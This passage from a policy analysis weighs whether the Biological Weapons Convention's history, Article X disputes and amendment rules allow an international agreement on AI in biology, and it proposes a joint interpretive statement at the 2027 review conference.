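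The BWC's record gives Lewis a good deal of support. The Arms Control Association's *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention* reports that members have explored most of the current topics before and failed to reach consensus on stronger rules for transparency, cooperation and compliance. In August 2026 they could not even agree whether to mention Article X in a non-binding sentence about national transfer rules. An AI agreement with a peaceful-use clause would lead to the same dispute.

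The best reply is that governments have reached this kind of compromise before, in worse times. On 5 August 1971, during the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts of the BWC. On 17 August, non-aligned states asked for the duty to cooperate, and six weeks later twelve countries from both blocs put forward a final draft that included it. The American ambassador said that the expanded article, "perhaps more than any other", reflected the basic aim of the talks. More recently, in November 2019, the CWC's members, including Russia and Britain, agreed to add the Novichok family of nerve agents to the treaty's lists, less than two years after Britain accused Russia of using one in Salisbury.

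These precedents have limits. One reason the drafters of Article X agreed quickly is that they settled so little, and governments have argued about its meaning ever since. The BWC's 2006 review conference reached a consensus that many people had doubted was possible, according to BWPP, which publishes Richard Guthrie's daily reports. It also gave the treaty its small secretariat. But members did not adopt the proposed action plan on Article X.

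Some analysts see better prospects now than Lewis does. Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, wanted BWC members to use President Trump's pledge to lead an international effort to enforce the treaty with an AI verification system. The pledge was about checking on governments, not limiting what AI systems may answer, and a year later the White House was warning against global governance of AI. Pacific Forum, a foreign policy institute in Honolulu, argues that open-source biological models could push governments to cooperate because countries share the risk. That would help meet Lewis's first condition, but China, whose companies release many of the best open models, would have to see the risk the same way.

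Lewis would prefer to amend the existing treaties, which is hard to reconcile with his wish for few negotiators. An amendment to the BWC takes effect only after a majority of members accept it, which now means at least 96 countries, and even then it binds only those that have accepted. Nearly all the governments that care most about Article X are members, and they would surely raise peaceful access. Updating the treaties still makes sense. INSS's *Biotechnologies and the Treaty Gap*, from a research institute at the US National Defense University, finds a serious mismatch between agreements written for state weapons programmes and technology now spread across universities and start-ups, but does not treat them as obsolete.

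A more modest option would be a joint statement at the 2027 review conference, where members can record a shared understanding without amending the treaty. They could state that Article III of the BWC, which bans helping others acquire biological weapons, covers help given through AI, and that Article X, which promises peaceful exchange, covers AI tools for biology. Exporters would have to accept this reading of Article X, and their critics would have to accept this reading of Article III. Any one government could still block the statement. It would also not address chemical weapons or cyberattacks, and each government would still decide what its companies must refuse.
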